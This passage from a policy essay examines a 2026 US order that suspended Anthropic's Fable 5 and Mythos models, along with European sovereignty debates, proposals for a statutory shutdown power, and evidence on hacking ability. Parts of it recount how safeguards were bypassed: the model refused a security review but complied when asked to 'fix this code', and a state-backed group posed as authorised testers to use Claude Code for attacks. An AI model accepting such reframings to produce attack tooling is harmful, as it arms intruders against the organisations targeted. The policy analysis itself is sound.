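If this argument is right, even a modest alternative to American models could make Europe much more secure. The argument is strongest for political pressure, where a government mainly needs to be able to say no. It is weaker for a sudden loss of access, because a provider with a tenth of the market could not take on everyone else's work in a day without a large reserve of chips. A modest alternative would help little if Europe were permanently restricted to weaker versions of American models, because its quality would then matter more than its market share.

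People who want a partial alternative disagree about how to build one. Hovland favours open-source systems that European institutions run on their own machines, where no foreign government can shut them down. Wachter prefers smaller models that need less electricity, and alliances with like-minded countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposes that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French Council wants public buyers to favour European suppliers, while The Economist warns against protectionism and asks governments for more energy, easier planning and looser rules for developers. Lagodinsky's consortium would spread the cost most widely, but its members would depend on one another, and any of them could withdraw its share of the machines.

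## The case that there is no kill switch

The US government says foreigners have mistaken a few safety measures for a weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made this the official response in a cable of 16 July 2026, which gave American diplomats around the world the same talking points. Some analysts outside government reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They accept that Washington can cut off its allies, but think doing so would be foolish and see the June order as a blunder.

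### The cable of 16 July

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Rubio's central claim in the cable was that neither pausing "narrow uses" nor requiring a 30-day test before a powerful new technology comes out amounts to a kill switch. He called the talk of one "exaggerated" and said it missed the nuances of American policy.

Much of the rest of the cable is advice on selling American AI. Rubio told diplomats to present American products as the best available, to describe attempts to build rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and money, and to oppose "so-called 'digital sovereignty'" initiatives. He defined these broadly enough to include limits on American firms' access to foreign markets, local storage rules, network fees and local rules on content moderation. Earlier in 2026 he had told diplomats to fight similar measures on data, so this part of the cable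 continues an older trade campaign.

The cable does not mention Anthropic, the June order or Trump's executive order on testing. Both of its examples are milder than what happened in June. A test before release delays a product that customers don't have yet. A pause on narrow uses might mean blocking requests for certain kinds of attack code, which Fable 5's own safeguards were built to do. Lutnick's letter covered every use, however harmless, of two models that customers were already using. The damage was fairly narrow, as a defender of the cable could point out, since it was limited to two models for 18 days and Anthropic's other models stayed on. But the order applied to every country in the world.

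Rubio's defense of "requiring" a test is also awkward for the White House, which insists that its testing system is voluntary.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more direct about the June limits on Fable and Mythos. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026), an interview published on the day of the cable, he said that officials had imposed the brief limits to keep infrastructure safe. An unnamed official similarly told Axios in June that the government needed time to harden its own systems. Helberg was defending a use of the power, which implies that the power exists.

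### Helberg's argument against copying

The White House referred Reuters's questions about the cable to the State Department, which pointed to Helberg's essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. In the essay, published on 23 June while both models were still off, Helberg attacks the idea that every country should own its own computers, data and models, and blames the United Nations for spreading it.

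Helberg's argument comes from business strategy. A company that copies an existing product faces competition that pushes its profits towards zero, while one that makes something new has the market to itself. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model in markets too small to support them. By the time the copies work, the leaders have moved on, and the result is "synchronized mediocrity". He would rather countries pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create what nobody else has.

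Helberg's example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no national manufacturer of the radios and base stations, so American companies bought them from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that run over the network. He argues that a country's lasting asset is its "learning loop", the knowledge its firms and institutions build up through use, and that any model it hoards will be obsolete within a year.

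He made the same case in Washington a week later, at a US-India business summit. The Tribune's *India crucial tech ally as US cautions nations against expensive AI sovereignty* quotes him warning that political voices overseas had "weaponised" sovereignty to mean rebuilding everything at home. He said the money and engineers put into that effort would produce "a subpar version of last year's innovations".

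The economics are hard to dispute as far as they go, and leading advocates of European technology accept them. Caffarra (2026), in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*, sets out the aims of the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which has the support of nearly 500 companies. She calls a complete European replacement for American technology unachievable. She wants European suppliers to win a larger share of European demand, mainly so that more of the profit and growth stays in Europe.

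Helberg inadvertently gives her a reason when he predicts that American firms, alone at the frontier, will keep "the fat margins" and "the commanding heights of the global economy". Elsewhere in the essay he says that the great platforms create more wealth for others than they capture. Both could be true, but a European finance minister would want to know how the gains would be divided.

The essay is less useful to a government that only wants protection against a cut-off, because a reserve model doesn't have to be original or profitable. A hospital can download one that someone else has built.

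The 5G example also depends on trust. American companies could safely buy foreign radios because they trusted the sellers and the governments behind them, and the radios were then in the United States. A customer of a hosted model has no equipment of its own to fall back on, and many Europeans have stopped trusting the government behind the seller. As Reiners points out, Helberg never discusses why Europe wants its own technology. He also doesn't mention the June order, though he was writing in its second week.

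### A hurried order, and a costly way to press an ally

In his October article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, Reiners makes the independent case that the fear is overblown. He describes the order as a "kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak" and says export controls were the only tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less harm to itself than by making America's most profitable companies switch off their services.

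The order's haste and its poor fit with its stated purpose support him, because someone trying to frighten Europe would probably have designed it better. IAPP's commentator, who also doubts that this was Europe's kill switch, calls nationality "a strange security filter". The order's terms barred a French or British expert defending a power grid but not an American criminal.

Coercion also needs a target and a demand. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) notes that the order singled out no country or organisation, and describes it as closer to a general withdrawal of the product from foreign markets. Washington made its demands to Anthropic, and no report describes it asking any foreign government for anything in return for access to Fable 5.

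"Only tool" is a slight exaggeration, since officials had first tried persuasion, and two weeks later a request was enough to get OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Still, there is no apparent faster way to compel an unwilling company. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted reports in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That suggests the government was reacting to one incident more than adopting a policy of rationing.

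This is a good answer to the fear of blackmail but a weak one to the fear of sudden loss. A hospital that loses its model is just as badly off whether the cutoff was deliberate or a mistake. Haste also makes the next order harder to predict, because staying on good terms with Washington doesn't protect a foreign government from a blunder.

Before the June order, an article on Tech Policy Press had already judged a deliberate cut-off of Europe unlikely because trade and investment between the US and Europe came to €1.6 trillion in 2023. It warned that even hinting at a cut-off could irreparably damage the relationship and erode American firms' dominance in Europe.

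Washington then went well beyond a hint, but the immediate damage was smaller than that. Reiners reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, later the same month. A short cut-off may therefore do too little damage to deter Washington from imposing one. A long one would do much more, as customers moved their work elsewhere and didn't come back.

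Reiners offers one sign that officials take this drawback seriously. In 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that a shortage would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. If officials reason that way about an adversary, they ought to do the same about France. But they had time to weigh the chip decision, whereas in June they believed they faced an urgent threat and acted despite the commercial interests of one of America's most valuable companies.

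### Which claim "no magic button" makes

Rubio's phrase could mean three things. It could mean that no official has a device for disabling foreign systems, and nothing in the June episode contradicts that. It could mean that Washington does not want to cut off its allies, which is roughly Reiners's view and may well be right. Or it could mean that Washington lacks the power to do so, which is very hard to reconcile with the letter Lutnick signed five weeks earlier.

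Kessler's July remark to Congress about BIS's tools made clear that other officials have not given up that power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), published 13 days after the cable, warns American developers that until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning.

The legal doubts about the June letter help Rubio's case a little, since a court might one day rule that export law does not cover hosted models. But they did not protect users' access, because Anthropic obeyed within hours. Chavez explains that sanctions law gives the government another route. The Treasury can block a named person or organisation, and American companies must then stop serving it, regardless of any contract.

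A case at the International Criminal Court illustrates how little such a cut-off resembles pressing a button. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and Microsoft and the court worked out the response between them. Khan then reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

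The US government once had something close to a real kill switch in GPS, the satellite navigation system, whose civilian signal the military used to degrade on purpose. Chavez recounts that the government stopped doing this in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites without the ability. Foreign pilots can rely on that because the hardware has changed. No hardware change could give foreign users of hosted models the same assurance, because the government's power over those models comes from statutes that only Congress can amend.

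### What the buyer owns

The cable says American companies can build large, independent AI infrastructure with supply chains that minimise the risk of backdoors. Its boldest line is about ownership: "They build it. It's yours." This fits poorly with Helberg's essay, which tells governments that owning a model is hardly worth the trouble. Chavez sees the same split in American policy circles, where some dismiss sovereignty as protectionism while a federal export programme uses it as a selling point.

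The claim that there is no kill switch is untrue for ordinary accounts on a hosted model, because the developer keeps the model and can cut off access. A promise about backdoors doesn't protect these users, because nobody needed a backdoor to switch off Fable 5.

American cloud companies sell something in between. Amazon runs a European cloud that is staffed by EU residents and governed separately from its other regions. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if an order forces the company to stop, and has pledged to challenge such an order. Google offers a version that customers can disconnect from outside networks entirely. Chavez says these arrangements make a cut-off slower and harder to hide but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. An isolated installation that contained a model's weights would presumably keep running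 after an order, but without updates, and keeping it running might put the customer or the provider in breach of the order.

The claim "It's yours" is closest to true for a data centre that a government buys outright and uses to run open-weight models. It would keep working if Washington later stopped exports. But American law would still apply to its chips, because the November rule also covers chips already installed. Chavez adds that officials can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", which matters to anyone whose data centre is half built.

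Singapore's case shows that partnership with the United States gives a buyer only limited protection. Singapore was among the seven countries that signed the first Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Eleven months later, BIS put it on the list of five countries to which suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips. BIS had a serious reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Southeast Asia had become a hub for smuggling, and that Singapore was the world's third-largest importer of AI chips relative to the size of its economy. An honest Singaporean company can keep its existing data centre, but it now needs American approval to enlarge it.

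### Reassurance without a promise

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that he sympathised with the security concerns behind the June order, since the models can greatly speed up complex hacking. But he argued that an administration that uses tariffs and sanctions against friends and enemies alike will struggle to sell this message. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, was harsher: "They have not shown us any indication that they are reliable partners."

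The State Department's later conduct has not made the message more convincing. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reported in August on a leaked letter in which the department warned 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Nothing in the report suggests a threat to withdraw models. But Helberg had described Pax Silica as a coalition, not a fortress, and a partner that must give up its other partnerships could reasonably doubt that description.

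Reiners is the most useful independent source for the government's case, but he also holds the government responsible for much of the fear. He thinks Washington could calm Europe by guaranteeing access to American AI. The EU asked for such a guarantee when it joined Pax Silica and, he writes, did not get even an informal one. He concludes that the administration wants its allies' loyalty while "reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient".

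Officials may have had an honest reason to refuse. Chavez argues that Washington can't credibly promise never to cut off an ally, because emergencies happen and a later president could revoke the promise overnight. But a narrower promise is possible. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called that promise "ironclad". It covers chips, not models, and isn't legally binding, but breaking it without a good reason would embarrass the US government.

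## The case for a power to block models, bound by statute

Some of the June order's critics want the US government to be able to stop a dangerous model. They object to a cabinet secretary doing it by private letter, on evidence that outsiders could not examine and under a law that may not cover hosted models. They want Congress to create the power openly and set its limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June, two days before the letter arrived. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or run. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could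 then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He also asks for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Amodei says he didn't ask for this power sooner because the dangers were still vague in 2023 and 2024, and he feared that early rules would create pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Mythos's hacking abilities changed his mind. He still supported a blocking power after the June order, but Anthropic said a blocking process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the process used for the order was not.

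Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the order, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. But Anthropic asked for stricter rules than its main rival, OpenAI, did. OpenAI's plan for federal rules, published eight days earlier, gave its outside evaluator no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

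### Who decides, and on what evidence

Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process, but he does not offer a design. A month before the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that American leadership in AI depends on better testing and security as well as faster models.

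Three more detailed proposals and one bill, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, differ on the questions Frazier and Klaassen raised in October about who would decide, what would be shut down and when. One of the proposals is Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants a new agency, while an Atlantic Council article proposes dividing the work among existing ones.

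| Question | Anthropic | Rasser | Atlantic Council | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An agency, which might have to sue to get a remedy | An independent agency built on CAISI | CAISI makes a finding; BIS enforces it | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| On what evidence? | Missing or flawed evaluations, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A finding that independent experts have validated | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm, under public criteria | An incident that has already happened outside testing |
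| What notice and appeal? | Fast court review | Written determination and court review | Notice before the order, then an appeal | A petition within 48 hours, an answer within five days, and a federal appeals court |
| How long can it last? | Provisional measures end unless a court upholds them | It lapses without a written determination in 30 days | 30 days, unless officials renew it with new evidence | No limit |
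| What smaller steps? | Fines, or a ban on releasing further models | A patch, narrower access, then temporary restrictions | A threshold separating patchable bugs from emergencies | Steps in proportion to the incident, such as suspending one account |

All four base the test on what the model can do or has done, not on the user's nationality. That makes them better suited to dealing with a jailbreak than the June order was.

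Anthropic's answer on evidence protects developers more than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. One of its suggested safeguards, which it calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own judgment of the risk. These violations include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a developer's or evaluator's finding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic presents its remedies and safeguards as options that legislators can combine, and admits there is much room for debate about them.

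Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government, but the agency he proposes could reach its own conclusions. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, largely in parallel with the testing that companies already do. An emergency review would take 72 hours, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had.

That depends on companies sharing what they know. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop volunteering information to CAISI if the government can use that information to restrict their models, so the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what they volunteer. Rasser's compulsory review largely avoids this problem, but it would create the mandatory gate that Trump's June executive order said it did not create.

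### Bills in Congress and state laws

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

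The sponsors presented the bill partly as a response to the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But the bill would probably not have covered that case, because the Secretary can act only after a "covered incident". Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but no one had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points to a similar gap in how the bill would treat the breach that prompted it, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

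Other bills would require disclosure. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities and security breaches. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers federal oversight of frontier developers. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws offering more protection, but no new bill text had appeared a week later.

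The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that has gone furthest, would expand the government's existing export powers without the independent finding or the 30-day limit that Rasser and the Atlantic Council article call for. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the bill had still passed only the House.

State laws are milder. Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois, and calls them all transparency legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

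The November elections improved the prospects for legislation, though not necessarily for a shutdown power. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted on the override, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the required 290 and 67 votes.

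### How June would have gone

Suppose Congress had already created Rasser's agency, with the public criteria and the requirement to report to Congress from the Atlantic Council article. The agency would have tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June. When Amazon's Andy Jassy took his warning to the Treasury Secretary two days later, officials would have passed it to the agency, which would have had until Sunday 14 June to check it.

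The agency would mainly have needed to find out what the bypass let an attacker do that other tools did not. If its tests had matched Anthropic's, in which much weaker models did the same thing, the problem would have been on the lowest step of Rasser's ladder. Anthropic would have had to fix the flaw and watch for misuse, and both models would have stayed available. Its customers would still have got the new classifier and its false alarms.

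If the agency had instead found that the technique gave users serious hacking abilities, it could have limited Fable 5 to vetted users while Anthropic fixed the model. Americans without approval would have lost access along with everyone else. Congress would have received the evidence within 48 hours of the order. In reality, four House members were still asking for the facts six days after Lutnick's letter.

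A time limit would have made less difference than its supporters suggest. The shutdown lasted 18 days, so a lawful order under either 30-day scheme could have lasted longer. The Atlantic Council article argues that a 30-day expiry would have kept the order from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip, but customers would have gained much more from the quick check and the milder steps than from a time limit.

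The result also depends on what officials were worried about. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and testing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed it. If the concern was one telecommunications firm with access to Mythos, the proportionate step was to end that firm's access. The proposals barely cover such cases. Unless Congress also wrote a standard for them, officials could return to export law whenever they described a problem as diversion.

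Under Anthropic's plan, which limits agency discretion, the government could probably have done very little. No evaluator had found that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator, because the plan excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer. The agency would have had to wait for someone else to repeat Amazon's work. Waiting would have been right if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but dangerous if Amazon's warning was as serious as officials believed.

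Speed would also have required staff that the government does not have. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, can also dismiss CAISI's head at will. Rasser proposes protected funding and fixed terms for the agency's leaders.

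### Permanence, large firms and foreign users

One objection is that a statute would make an exceptional power permanent. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, thinks Anthropic invited regulation but saw the June order as a step towards the "centralization of control over advanced computation". A law that gave the same officials firmer authority could make that worse.

Supporters can reply that the government still has this power. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Rasser would also have the new law expire unless Congress renewed it.

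The reply is only partly convincing, because the present power is legally weak and a court might reject it. A clear statute would remove that doubt, so courts would be less able to stop an official who acted in bad faith but followed the procedure. Giving the government a clearer power in return for set procedures makes sense if Congress bars use of the existing power at the same time. The Atlantic Council article comes closest to proposing this when it says BIS should enforce restrictions only on the basis of a written CAISI finding.

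Another objection is that testing and reporting favour companies that can afford them. Anthropic would exempt developers with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless they spend over $1 billion a year on research and development, but this could leave a dangerous model from a smaller company outside the rules. Rasser argues that the existing system favours insiders more, since in June the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He would fund the agency from taxes rather than industry fees, and accredit several competing evaluators. But he also hopes that American certification will attract buyers abroad, which would give certified companies an advantage over those outside the scheme.

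For people outside the United States, the hardest objection to answer is that even a fair process would be under American control. Under Lieu's bill, a company that received an order would have to notify its users as far as practicable, so a hospital in Lyon would learn what was happening to its model, but only the company could appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader shift in which decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

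The US government does not accept this kind of dependence for itself. Just Security quotes a presidential memorandum, issued in June a week before the shutdown, saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system American forces rely on unless the government knows and approves. Allied governments have no comparable protection against the US government.

Rasser proposes that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security evaluations, starting with an existing network of ten governments and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The governments would then agree on common test standards and, much later, align their export controls. Under this arrangement, a British or Korean laboratory could show that a jailbreak was minor before the United States issued an order. American officials would have a reason to listen, though the laboratory would have no vote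 on the order.

Foreign users would gain most from court review, since a company that won its case in Washington could restore service everywhere. They would still depend on the company being willing to sue, and Anthropic was unwilling to do so in June.

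## The case against controlling access, and what the security evidence shows

Even a well-drafted statute would be of little use if restricting a model didn't keep its abilities from attackers. Many security specialists think the June order failed to do this and weakened the people who defend computer systems.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track exported machines by serial number, assess the buyer's storage and visit the site to check how the machines are used. With a hosted model, officials have nothing to inspect, and users can disguise their location. Nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

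This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it is weaker against restricting a hosted model altogether. The developer's servers are a chokepoint, as a port is for physical goods, but they also allow access to be withdrawn later. Officials can rarely recover a machine that has reached the wrong factory, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer in one evening.

Other critics object that similar models stayed on sale. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, an article for the think tank Foreign Policy in Focus, Michael Aaron Cody (2026) points out that the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model had completed the same simulated attack on a company network as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, though less often. Cody concludes that the order did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage.

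He also rejects the comparison with controls on chip-making equipment, which he accepts have slowed China. He argues that chips are heavy and few companies make them, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That applies to published or stolen weights, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers of Anthropic and its hosts. The difficulty with restricting access was instead that other developers had built models with much the same abilities.

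### What defenders lost

Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on the jailbreak, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then worked by hand through several steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

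Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. In her view, a developer could not block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software. Her description also suggests why officials and defenders read the same report so differently. A script that tests a fix usually has to try to exploit the flaw, so running it on an unrepaired system shows that an attack works. Such a script may be the demonstration code that Anthropic later acknowledged.

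Moussouris had seen a similar problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and dozens of other countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered researchers' reports of flaws to software makers and responses to break-ins. Cody recounts that protests from researchers and industry forced the Commerce Department to withdraw its proposed rule. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the wording and won exemptions for defensive work.

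For its first two weeks, the June order had no such exemption, even for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied for defensive security work. The experts who signed the open letter against the order wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They added that Fable 5's safeguards had been a source of jokes on launch day because the model refused basic defensive tasks.

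Those points partly weaken the complaint about harm to defenders. If other models were nearly as good and Fable 5 refused much of the work, most security teams could switch tools fairly easily. The loss was probably greater for organisations using Mythos 5, which had looser filters than any model the public could buy.

A lasting drawback is that Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. In *Fable 5 is back* (2026), Immersive Labs, a security training company, complains that defenders got back a more restricted tool while attackers could download an open-weight model. The company still supports restricting Mythos, but it objects to treating the public model, whose reported abilities were already common, like Mythos.

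### What a delay can buy

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, so could America's adversaries. A jailbreak is often just text, so someone who discovers one can post it, and anyone with an account can try it the same day. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards for all users at once, as Anthropic did, but the model remains exposed until then. Pausing access while the developer repairs the safeguards is therefore a reasonable precaution if the jailbreak unlocks something dangerous.

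A longer delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself, which limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The benefit depends on how quickly software makers write fixes and customers install them. Still, it is hard to believe that critical software would have been safer if attackers had got the model on the same day.

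This supports Anthropic's decision in April better than Lutnick's order in June. A head start helps defenders only if they can use the better model during it, and the order took Mythos 5 away from them too. If rivals need four to seven months to catch up, as recent tests suggest, an 18-day shutdown takes away roughly a tenth of the defenders' lead.

But the fear that foreign governments would misuse these models was realistic. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-backed group. Cody writes that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology firms, financial institutions, chemical companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised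 tests.

Cody concludes that no export rule could have prevented the campaign, because an attacker's prompts can look just like a defender's. He is probably right about prompts, but the campaign ran through Anthropic's service, where the company could observe it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have noticed.

### Copying a model through its answers

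Officials also have reason to limit foreign access to prevent distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, the distillation would help more than one competitor, because Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights for anyone to download.

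The dates raise doubts about whether the June order helped. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, after Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days in June and about two weeks in July. Either Moonshot worked very quickly or Fable contributed little to K3. In both cases, the shutdown did not prevent the copying that Kratsios alleges.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may have kept some dangerous skills out of K3. K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at building attacks, as one would expect if its developers had learned from a model that blocked most advanced hacking questions. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into security skills.

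A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that models copied without permission never match the full performance of the original. The web article *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this, citing a test in which GLM 5.1, a Chinese model allegedly trained on answers from Opus 4.6, was better than Opus 4.6 at rediscovering and exploiting real security flaws. This is weak evidence, because the copying is unproven and the test was small and private, but it suggests that officials can't rely on copies being worse.

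### How far open-weight models trail

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most useful public measurements of how long a lead lasts. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program. AISI also used simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to get from first access to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours.

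The leading open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, during the shutdown. It matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on the simulated network. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not tune its setup for them.

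The American testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the model's hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

The gap looked much wider when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together later in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an exploit (a working attack) for each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code they like. With their safeguards switched off, the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

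On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, which closed much of the gap in building exploits. In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic's researchers also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40.

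Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of a cheap competitor, but other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model for hacking so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 complex attack scenarios. The article also cites an estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, that the model is about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer gap, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

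The lag also depends on the skill, and there may be almost none at finding flaws. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of this skill, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In November the Israeli firm A Security tested several models on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. The firm didn't test Anthropic's models. GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own figures.

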